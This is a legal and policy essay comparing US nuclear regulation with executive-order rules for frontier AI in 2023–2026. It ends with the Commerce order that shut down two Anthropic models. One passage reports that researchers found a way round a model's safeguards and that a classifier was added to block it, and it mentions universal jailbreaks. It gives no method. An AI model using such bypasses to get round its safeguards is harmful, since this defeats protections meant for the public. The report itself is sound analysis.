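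Rehnquist also wrote that the decision to try nuclear power belonged to Congress. Nuclear energy might or might not turn out to be cheap and safe, but "Congress has made a choice to at least try nuclear energy", and judges should not reopen that choice while claiming to review an agency. He was especially scathing about a second case, over two reactors at Midland, Michigan. The utility had applied to build them in 1969. Seven years later the appeals court sent the permit back to the agency, partly because the safeguards committee had mentioned "other problems" without explaining them to lay readers.

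The ruling does hurt opponents of a project, because cross-examination is one of the few ways an outsider can expose a weak expert. The appeals court had thought the testimony of the agency's main witness on waste was thin. The Supreme Court left open whether the evidence was good enough to support the rule, and returned to that question in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (1983).

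The NRC's table assumed that waste buried in salt beds would never leak once the site was sealed. The NRC admitted that this was uncertain, since water might get in through a geological fault, for example, or after people dug there, but it told licensing boards not to weigh the uncertainty again for each plant. The appeals court called that arbitrary, and the Supreme Court reversed 8–0. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor noted that the assumption had a limited purpose and that the table overestimated leaks before sealing. She added that the NRC was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", and that a court reviewing such predictions must generally be "at its most deferential".

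Zero was an odd number for the NRC to choose for a risk that everyone called uncertain. The choice was partly a judgment that the benefits of licensing reactors now justified a small chance of harm to people thousands of years away, and expertise in geology gives no one a special claim to make that judgment. O'Connor wrote that the basic policy belonged to Congress, the agencies it had empowered, the states and ultimately the public. More than forty years later, the United States still has no permanent site for waste from power plants, so nobody has tested the NRC's prediction.

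McChesney (1983) points out in *Vermont Yankee Revisited* that this was the second time the Supreme Court had reversed the same appeals court over the same rule. The litigation lasted from 1974 to 1983, but the Vermont plant operated throughout, so the delay cost the industry much less than it would have if the plant had had to wait for a final ruling.

### One in a billion and one in a thousand

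For benzene, the justices first had to work out what Congress had chosen. Benzene, an ingredient of petrol and many solvents, causes leukaemia at high doses. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires exposure limits that protect every worker from toxic substances "to the extent feasible". OSHA presumed that no dose of a carcinogen was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise, so it set limits as low as industry could manage. In February 1978 it cut the benzene limit from 10 parts per million to 1, without finding that exposure at the old limit had ever caused leukaemia.

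The Supreme Court struck the new limit down in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Five justices voted against OSHA, for different reasons. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality, reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of all risk, so OSHA first had to find that the workplace posed a significant risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant. But a reasonable person might well see a significant risk, he wrote, if regularly breathing petrol vapour with 2% benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal.

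OSHA estimated that the benzene rule covered 629,000 exposed workers. If each faced a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, about 629 would die, and at one in a billion, almost certainly none would. The plurality left OSHA to decide where between those odds a risk becomes significant. OSHA's consultant estimated that only 30,000 workers were exposed to 1 part per million or more, which would reduce the 629 deaths to about 30.

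Stevens's examples also use different units, since one is for a single drink and the other is for a long habit. Someone who drinks eight glasses of water a day for 70 years has about 204,000 drinks. At one in a billion each, the lifetime risk is about one in 5,000, a fifth of the risk he thought might be significant. Units would matter even more for AI, because a model that answers a billion requests a day would cause about one serious harm daily if the chance per request were one in a billion.

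Justice Thurgood Marshall and three other dissenters thought the plurality had rewritten the law to suit its own policy views. OSHA had found that nobody could yet calculate, even roughly, how many lives the lower limit would save. That is normal for a new danger, so a regulator who must first show a significant risk may have to wait until people are harmed. The plurality replied that OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty, and could err towards overprotection if reputable scientists supported its assumptions. OSHA later produced the risk estimates and set the limit at 1 part per million in 1987, nine years after its first attempt.

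Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote. He thought Congress should have decided whether to accept some future deaths because preventing them would cost too much. An early version of the bill had required standards under which no worker would suffer any harm. Senators worried that this was impossible, so they added a feasibility limit, which Rehnquist called "a legislative mirage" because each member could see in it whatever he liked. Congress could have told OSHA to weigh lives against costs, or to put lives first until an industry was about to collapse. In his view, it had left that choice to the labour secretary. He would have struck the provision down, but no other justice joined him.

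His objection also fits nuclear power. "Adequate protection" is as vague as "to the extent feasible" about how many deaths are tolerable. The NRC chose a number itself in 1986, when it set a safety goal that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of dying in an accident. About one American in 2,000 died in an accident each year, so the goal worked out at roughly one death per two million people a year. After Congress decided that the country would have reactors, unelected commissioners decided how safe they should be.

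### What *Loper Bright* changed

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled *Chevron*, the 1984 decision that required courts to defer to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes. Chief Justice Roberts relied on a section of the Administrative Procedure Act that requires courts to decide all relevant questions of law. The same section requires judges to defer to an agency's fact-finding and policymaking, and the ruling did not change that.

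*Baltimore Gas* would therefore probably come out the same way today, because whether salt beds will hold waste is a factual prediction. The meaning of "feasible", however, is a question of law, so judges would decide it without deferring to OSHA, much as the justices did in 1980, four years before *Chevron*.

Congress can still give an agency the power to define a term if it does so clearly. One of Roberts's examples is a nuclear law that requires companies to report any defect that could create "a substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations which the Commission shall promulgate". He also accepted that words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable" leave an agency some flexibility, and "adequate protection" looks like a similar phrase. Courts then check that the agency has stayed within its limits and given good reasons. If Congress directed an agency to define "dangerous capability"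 in an AI statute by regulation, the agency's definition would be much easier to defend in court than if Congress used the phrase without delegating its definition.

### The 2025 order

On 23 May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which instructs the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. According to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, the order directs the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. Congress had taken a similar job away from the safety regulator in 1974. Three weeks after the order, Trump removed Christopher Hanson, a commissioner who had chaired the NRC under President Joe Biden. Hanson said Trump removed him without cause. The Supreme Court's 2026 rulings have since ended the kind of protection from removal he was relying on.

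There is a case for the order. The NRC approved no construction of new power reactors between 1978 and 2012, and although weak demand explains much of that, companies also complained for years about slow and expensive reviews. Congress partly agreed, and passed laws in 2019 and 2024 telling the NRC to modernise. Voters can also hold an elected president responsible if he speeds up the agency and a reactor fails. The case against the order is that Congress separated the promotion of nuclear power from its safety regulation by statute, and a president has now weakened that separation by order alone. The next president could reverse the change in the same way, which makes it hard for companies to plan reactors.

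The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has proposed extensive changes to its rules. One proposal is 553 pages long (Patel 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that supports advanced reactors, counted eight proposed rules with comment periods in July and August 2026 (*NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*). A September proposal covered existing plants as well as new applicants (Hale 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

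Proposed rules do not bind anyone, though, and the NRC finalised its first major reactor rule under the order only on 22 October 2026, 17 months after Trump signed it. The rule lets companies support an application with test data from military and Energy Department reactors. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that the NRC proposed it in April and received 136 comments. Applicants must still meet every existing requirement and point out how their plant differs from the test reactor. The NRC's text also cites a separate 2025 order that put independent agencies' rules under White House review. Even with that control, the president had to wait for the ordinary rulemaking procedure, which took far longer than the tariff announcements did.

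In November the NRC changed the role of the safeguards committee that Congress had strengthened in 1957. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that a new rule focuses the committee's reviews on new designs and other important safety issues. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change, and it makes sense to have scarce experts concentrate on unfamiliar reactors. The NRC issued it as a direct final rule, which skips the usual proposal stage unless serious objections arrive. But in 1978 the Supreme Court said that the committee had to review every construction permit application. If an opponent sues on that ground, judges will interpret the statute without deferring to the NRC, as *Loper Bright* requires. *Loper Bright*, which many people saw as a victory for industry, could therefore slow down a president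 who wants more reactors.

### Why the scheme lasted

The 1954 act is still the basic law of civil nuclear power. One explanation is that Congress itself chose to allow nuclear power. Opponents could not get reactors banned in court, because *Vermont Yankee* left that choice to Congress, where they needed a majority in both chambers. This let companies build plants that would take decades to pay for themselves. After part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the NRC paused licensing, wrote stricter rules and resumed licensing under the same act.

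The other explanation is that the technology hardly changed. Nearly every American power reactor is a light-water reactor of a type that companies were already building in the 1960s, so the NRC could spend decades learning about one kind of machine. Its rules also lasted because, for much of that time, hardly anyone applied to build a new reactor. When companies did propose very different designs, the old rules fit them poorly. In January 2019 Congress told the NRC to write a new framework for these designs by the end of 2027. A month later, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that often became incoherent within a page. An AI framework that took almost nine years to write would have come too late for nearly all the AI development since then.

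Each explanation seems right about a different part of the scheme. The decision to have a licensed private industry lasted because Congress made it and only Congress could undo it. The detailed rules lasted mainly because reactors stayed the same, and Executive Order 14300 targets those rules while leaving the act in place. For frontier models, this suggests that Congress should specify in the statute who decides and what standard they apply, and let an agency change the technical thresholds quickly. The nuclear record can't prove that such a split would work when technology changes fast, because reactor technology never did while the scheme was in force. The new reactor designs now going through the NRC are the first serious test of such a split.

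## Rules made by executive order, from the 2023 reporting duty to the 2026 voluntary review

Congress has passed no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for frontier models, so presidents have made most of the federal rules. In 2023 Joe Biden used an old statute to make developers tell the government what they were building. In 2026 Donald Trump asked developers to let the government test their models before release, without relying on a particular statute.

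### The 2023 reporting duty

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. Most of the order consists of instructions to federal departments, but one section applied to private companies. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications). By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about a fifth of that. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

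Nobody needed permission to train or release a model, but companies above the threshold had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how they protected the weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster at that threshold would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

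The legal basis for the 2023 reporting duty was the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War. The Act is best known for letting the president require companies to fill military orders first, but it also lets him require them to report information he needs to administer it. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks up to a year in prison or a fine of up to $10,000, which is small for a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on one training run.

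Free-market groups and many Republicans thought Biden had stretched the Act. They argued that Congress had written a law about supplying the armed forces, and he was using it to supervise a commercial product in peacetime, with reports that had no end date. If a chatbot's safety tests count as national defence, almost any industry could. The administration argued that Commerce had used the same power for decades to survey industries the military depends on. That is a good argument for the questions about training plans and weights, but a weaker one for the safety tests, which have more to do with protecting the public than with military supply. No court ever ruled on the dispute.

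Commerce began by surveying individual companies, and by late January 2024 the White House had announced that it had used the Act to compel reports. On 11 September 2024 the department published a draft of a general regulation, which it never finalized. Companies would have had to report every quarter on large training runs planned for the next six months, then answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The department expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds.

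Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, in a document that rescinded dozens of Biden's orders and gave no separate reason for this one. By the dates in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), order 14110 had lasted 448 days. Commerce had 90 days to impose the reporting duty, so the duty lasted 358 days counting from that deadline. Four weeks after the revocation, xAI released Grok 3, which outside researchers believe was the first public model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for reporting.

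### The draft Trump rejected and the order he signed

In 2024, under Biden, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let a testing unit in the Commerce Department examine their models before release. Trump's officials renamed the unit the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and renegotiated the agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined by May 2026. The voluntary agreements outlasted the compulsory reports, probably because companies get a free examination by people with access to classified intelligence and the government sees their models early.

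After Anthropic revealed in April what Mythos Preview could do to software, some officials wanted more than this. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that officials briefly considered licensing the most powerful models. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but rejected it a few hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks objected, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He signed a revised version in private on 2 June.

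The biggest change was to cut the time the government could examine a model from a reported 90 days in earlier drafts to 30 in the final order. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* calls this a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions. CSIS thought the order showed that the people who want AI to move fast were still in charge, but *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats it as a fairly major win for the administration's safety advocates because almost everything else in the leaked draft survived. The factions settled the limit among themselves, and because an executive order doesn't go through public comment, outsiders had no formal chance to argue for 90 days and no right to an explanation of why it was cut to 30.

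Executive Order 14409 gives three departments 60 days to complete two tasks, one of which is to build a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own secret systems, decides which models qualify. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this gives the final say to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian one. The NSA has the expertise for this role because it has the best hackers in government, but it also uses software flaws for spying, which gives it its own interest in early access to models that find them.

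The departments must also design a voluntary framework under which a developer may ask whether its model qualifies and then give the government access for up to 30 days. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), those 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose, so the public may wait much longer. News reports such as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026) instead described the period as a month before public release.

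Section 3(c), the clause the industry cared about most, states that nothing in Section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The 2026 order lets the government examine models more closely than the 2023 order did, but for fewer dangers. Officials can now test the model itself, while Biden's officials only received paperwork. But the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen if it was poor at hacking. In 2023 a company could also work out for itself whether it had passed 10²⁶ operations, while now only the NSA can tell it whether its model is covered. A president can issue such an order quickly but needs Congress to fund it. The Congressional Research Service notes that this one comes with no new money, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse on software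 flaws that it is supposed to set up.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but offered it only as "a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners". The company said the government had asked for this and knew who the partners were. Chief executive Sam Altman called it "bad news" and wrote that he had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* collects these statements, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the limited release to government pressure.

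The reported approval came 12 days after the announcement, far faster than any regulator in the nuclear cases acted. But on 26 June the voluntary framework did not exist, and the deadline for writing it was five weeks away. Nobody had published a test that GPT-5.6 had to pass, a reason for the delay, or an explanation of what had changed by 8 July. Altman's message suggests that OpenAI would not have chosen a delay, though it may have shared the government's worry and thought a short one wise.

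When Trump signed the order, a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, argued that it would become an involuntary approval system. The writer's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites GPT-5.6 as proof. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion. Both are right about how the system works for the biggest companies, but one export order and one delayed release are weak evidence of a settled practice.

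### What a court could review

OpenAI would have had difficulty challenging the request in court. The Administrative Procedure Act lets judges review a final agency action, meaning a step that ends an agency's deliberation and has legal consequences, and a request has no legal consequences. OpenAI could have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June without breaking a law, and the government's lawyers would have cited section 3(c) to show that no licence existed. Like most executive orders, 14409 also has a clause denying that it creates enforceable rights. A challenge to the order itself would have been even harder, because the president is not an agency under the Act. The dispute was over by 8 July, probably before a judge could have held a full hearing.

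Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the order rests on broad executive discretion and seeks to avoid both ordinary rulemaking and accountability in court. Judges in the tariff cases had a statute to interpret, but they would have none here, because a president doesn't need a statute to ask for voluntary cooperation.

The Supreme Court recognises that a request can be a threat. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable and thanked them in advance for their cooperation. Officially, they were free to ignore the lists. The Court held the practice unconstitutional, observing that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats". In 2024 it unanimously applied the same rule to a New York official accused of pressing insurers to drop the National Rifle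 Association. But both cases concerned speech, and it is uncertain how far releasing a model counts as speech. A developer would also have to prove the threat, which is difficult if nobody made one aloud. Customers who lost access to a model would have a weaker case. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people whose posts social media companies had suppressed lost because they could not show that government pressure had caused the suppression.

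The government hardly needs to state the threat, because it can restrict a developer's exports and is also a large customer. OpenAI signed its contract to provide AI on the Defense Department's classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic in a dispute over similar work. A company in that position might lose a product or a contract by refusing, while agreeing means a delay of a couple of weeks. Agreeing is the safer choice even if the company thinks the request is mistaken and would probably win in court.

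### The unpublished framework

On 4 August, officials went through a draft of the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The administration reportedly finished it within days, close to the deadline, but has not published it. Only companies that might take part know the details. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes the resentment of developers who have to guess what it contains.

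On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to release the White House AI framework. The signatories to ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which usually want less regulation, and Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress, which usually want more. The signatories accept that the government may have to withhold some portions for national security, but ask for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also warn that a rulebook known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies.

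There is a decent argument for keeping the hacking test secret. A published test would show attackers which abilities worry the government, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. That argument doesn't apply to how long a review lasts, who picks the trusted partners or how a company can appeal, but the administration has kept those secret too.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, reports that in October outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent. If the framework forbids the kind of access that Britain's AI Security Institute had to Mythos Preview, it would remove one of the few public checks on what companies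 and the US government say about a model.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI). Six companies signed: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft attended the August meeting but did not sign. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to voluntary safety standards, including independent audits and protections against AI systems getting into places they should not. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

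The accord contained no dates. The White House published a schedule in a post on X 65 days later, on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's task force, the Super Intelligence Force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

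None of the dates has arrived, so it is too early to say whether the companies will keep their promises. The promises are easy to meet on paper. A company could meet the second by signing a contract on December 31, because the accord sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, so developers still decide the acceptable level of risk, as they did in April.

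It may have more force than it appears to because, as with GPT-5.6, the officials involved could use their other powers to put pressure on companies. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force, and one of his vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can act against companies that deceive the public, which might include a company that advertises an audit it never commissioned. The task force has also told the companies to report incidents, as Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) describes, and warned that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility.

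### Is it better than nothing?

| | Order 14110 | Order 14409 | Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 30 October 2023 | 2 June 2026 | 29 September 2026 |
| Statute used | Defense Production Act | None | None |
| Who is covered | Anyone training above 10²⁶ operations (lower for biology) | Models that pass a classified hacking threshold | Six signatories |
| What they do | Report plans, security and test results | May give the government up to 30 days' access | Form teams, hire auditors, write standards |
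| Legal duty to comply | Yes | No | No |
| Status in early December 2026 | Revoked after 448 days | In force | First deadlines on 31 December |

The best defence of the 2026 arrangements is that nothing else was available. When Mythos Preview appeared in April, Congress had no law ready, and the administration has used a separate order, 14365, to discourage states from writing their own. A compulsory licence with no statute behind it would probably have failed in court, for the same reasons the tariffs did. By early August the government had a test, a process and the cooperation of the main developers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took far longer over its first major rule under Trump's reactor order, and AI models, unlike reactors, were improving every few weeks. The threshold in a voluntary system can also change whenever the models do. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive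 order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in September Vice President JD Vance defended working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Section 3(c) of the order rules out licensing, but NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the same section creates what a workable licensing law would need, a government test for whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. On this view, the order is useful preparation whatever Congress later decides.

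The criticism is mostly about who controls the process. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democrats, or holds back one company's model while a rival backed by the president's family goes on sale. Neither is known to have happened, but under a secret framework outsiders would not find out, and the company that lost would have good reason to keep quiet. The James Madison Institute, a free-market group that favours voluntary testing, had warned before Trump signed the order that a choke point built with good intentions becomes a political tool for whoever inherits it.

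PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported in late June that some in the industry wanted a return to Biden-style regulation, which they had helped to end 17 months earlier. This makes practical sense because Order 14110 was public, asked companies for reports, and let them choose their release dates.

The next president can revoke order 14409 as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's. That would also cancel its disclaimer about licensing. The classified test, the staff who run it and the companies' habit of asking before they launch would remain.

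## The June 2026 order that shut down two Anthropic models

OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. Two weeks earlier Anthropic had refused a similar request, and the Commerce Department responded with an order that threatened criminal penalties. The order lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful.

### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of vetted partners could use it, for defensive security work. Anthropic had spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute. A person close to the company said the government had approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw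 risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, found a way round Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. According to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's Lawfare article *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused.

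At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to send either model abroad or release it to any foreign person, meaning anyone who was not a US citizen or permanent resident. That included foreign employees in Anthropic's American offices. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whose access the order did not restrict. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, which was evaluating the models at the time, also lost access.

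More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent him twelve questions. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a legal software company and Anthropic customer, sued the government.

Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, let organisations on an attached list use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The list covered over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models,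 and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

### The bypass

Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Other officials gave broader reasons. Sacks said the bypass made Fable usable as a cyber weapon. An administration official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

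That last reason has little to do with exports, since an American criminal could attack an unhardened system too. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted Fable off the market for everyone and used export law because they knew Anthropic could comply only by shutting it down. The evidence fits this reading fairly well, because officials had first asked Anthropic to pause the release entirely.

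Anthropic replied on the night of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), complaining that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It understood the bypass as asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It said the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them without any bypass. Anthropic added that no model on the market could resist every such bypass, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new releases.

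Anthropic later tested this claim. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws as Fable. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. Kimi comes from a Chinese company, Moonshot, so Chinese intelligence did not need Fable for this task.

Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, and they cover only one technique. The company itself expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks most of what the safeguards block, and officials could reasonably see a small bypass as a warning of a larger one. But by 24 June the government had not publicly explained its concern, so outsiders could not weigh its evidence against Anthropic's.

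The two sides settled the matter with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic trained the classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The settlement therefore made the product somewhat less useful to ordinary programmers in order to protect against a technique that Anthropic thought was harmless.

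### The legal theory

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that a specified export now needs a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that runs export controls, sends these letters privately, and they take effect without the public comment that a regulation normally needs. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that BIS has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before it writes a public rule. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) mentions that Nvidia, the chip designer, received such letters in 2025. But BIS had never sent one about an AI model, or one that covered every foreigner anywhere.

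Lutnick cited two sources of authority. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which requires Commerce to control emerging technologies essential to national security. The section allows interim controls and gives the example of informing a person that an export needs a licence, which is almost exactly what Lutnick's letter did. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the power before.

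The same sentence of the statute limits interim controls to technology that the government has already identified as emerging, through a process that involves several departments and a public comment period. Nobody has pointed to such a process for Fable or Mythos. The four House members asked in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether Commerce had followed the required process and, if not, what allowed it to skip it.

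The other authority was 15 C.F.R. 744.22, a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in one of a list of countries, which includes China, Russia and Venezuela. The letter covered all foreign persons, so even a Canadian programmer needed a licence. Commerce could answer that intelligence services open accounts through front companies in friendly countries. They do, but the same risk applies to nearly everything sold online. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' hacking abilities give the finding of risk a factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on that ground unprecedented.

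Both authorities depend on something being exported. A user in Toronto who asks Fable a question receives only an answer. The model's weights stay on a server, which for frontier models is typically in the United States, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

Under US export law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. An American company that shows a controlled manufacturing process to a visiting Chinese engineer has exported it to China, even if the engineer never goes home. The question for Fable is therefore whether answering a prompt releases the model.

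Rozenshtein separates three things that Commerce might have meant to control. The weights are the easiest case, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But ordinary users never get the weights, so a control on them would have mainly affected Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company probably needed to fix the bypass.

The model's answers are a harder case. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter imposed the requirement on the models themselves and named no controlled item that their answers would help to build. Most of Fable's answers are about things like spreadsheets or essays and could not qualify.

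The order cut off access to the models. In 2016 BIS wrote that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release because it doesn't reveal the technology. In three advisory opinions on cloud software, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS also concluded that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website when Lutnick sent his letter.

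Commerce's best reply is that giving out enough of a model's answers amounts to slowly releasing the model, because another lab can train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. A foreign lab that sends Fable millions of questions can copy some of its abilities this way without seeing its weights, and Anthropic itself has often accused Chinese labs of doing this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule leaves out finished programs. If that laborious copying doesn't count as a release, distillation probably doesn't either. The comparison is good but incomplete, because distillation may be much cheaper than reverse engineering.

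Anthropic also had a possible defence in the exception for published software, 15 C.F.R. 734.7, which takes software out of the regulations once its owner has made it widely available. Before 12 June, anyone could pay to use Fable. The defence fits awkwardly with the argument that users never receive the model, since software that nobody has received is hard to call published. It works better as a fallback if Commerce persuaded a judge that answering a prompt releases the model, because Anthropic would then already have released Fable to the general public, which looks a lot like publishing it. The exception would not help with Mythos 5, which only chosen partners could use.

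A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would amend the 2018 law so that BIS could regulate remote access to controlled items. According to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, five months before the Fable order. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced their own version the month before the House vote. In August, PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* still listed the House bill as being in the Senate Banking Committee.

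Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. Judges would give that some weight but probably not much, because one chamber's vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove a doubt. Even if enacted, the bill wouldn't settle the Fable dispute, because it concerns remote access to items already under export control, and Commerce would still have to show that an AI model is such an item. The Biden administration put some model weights on the control list in January 2025, but four months later the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule.

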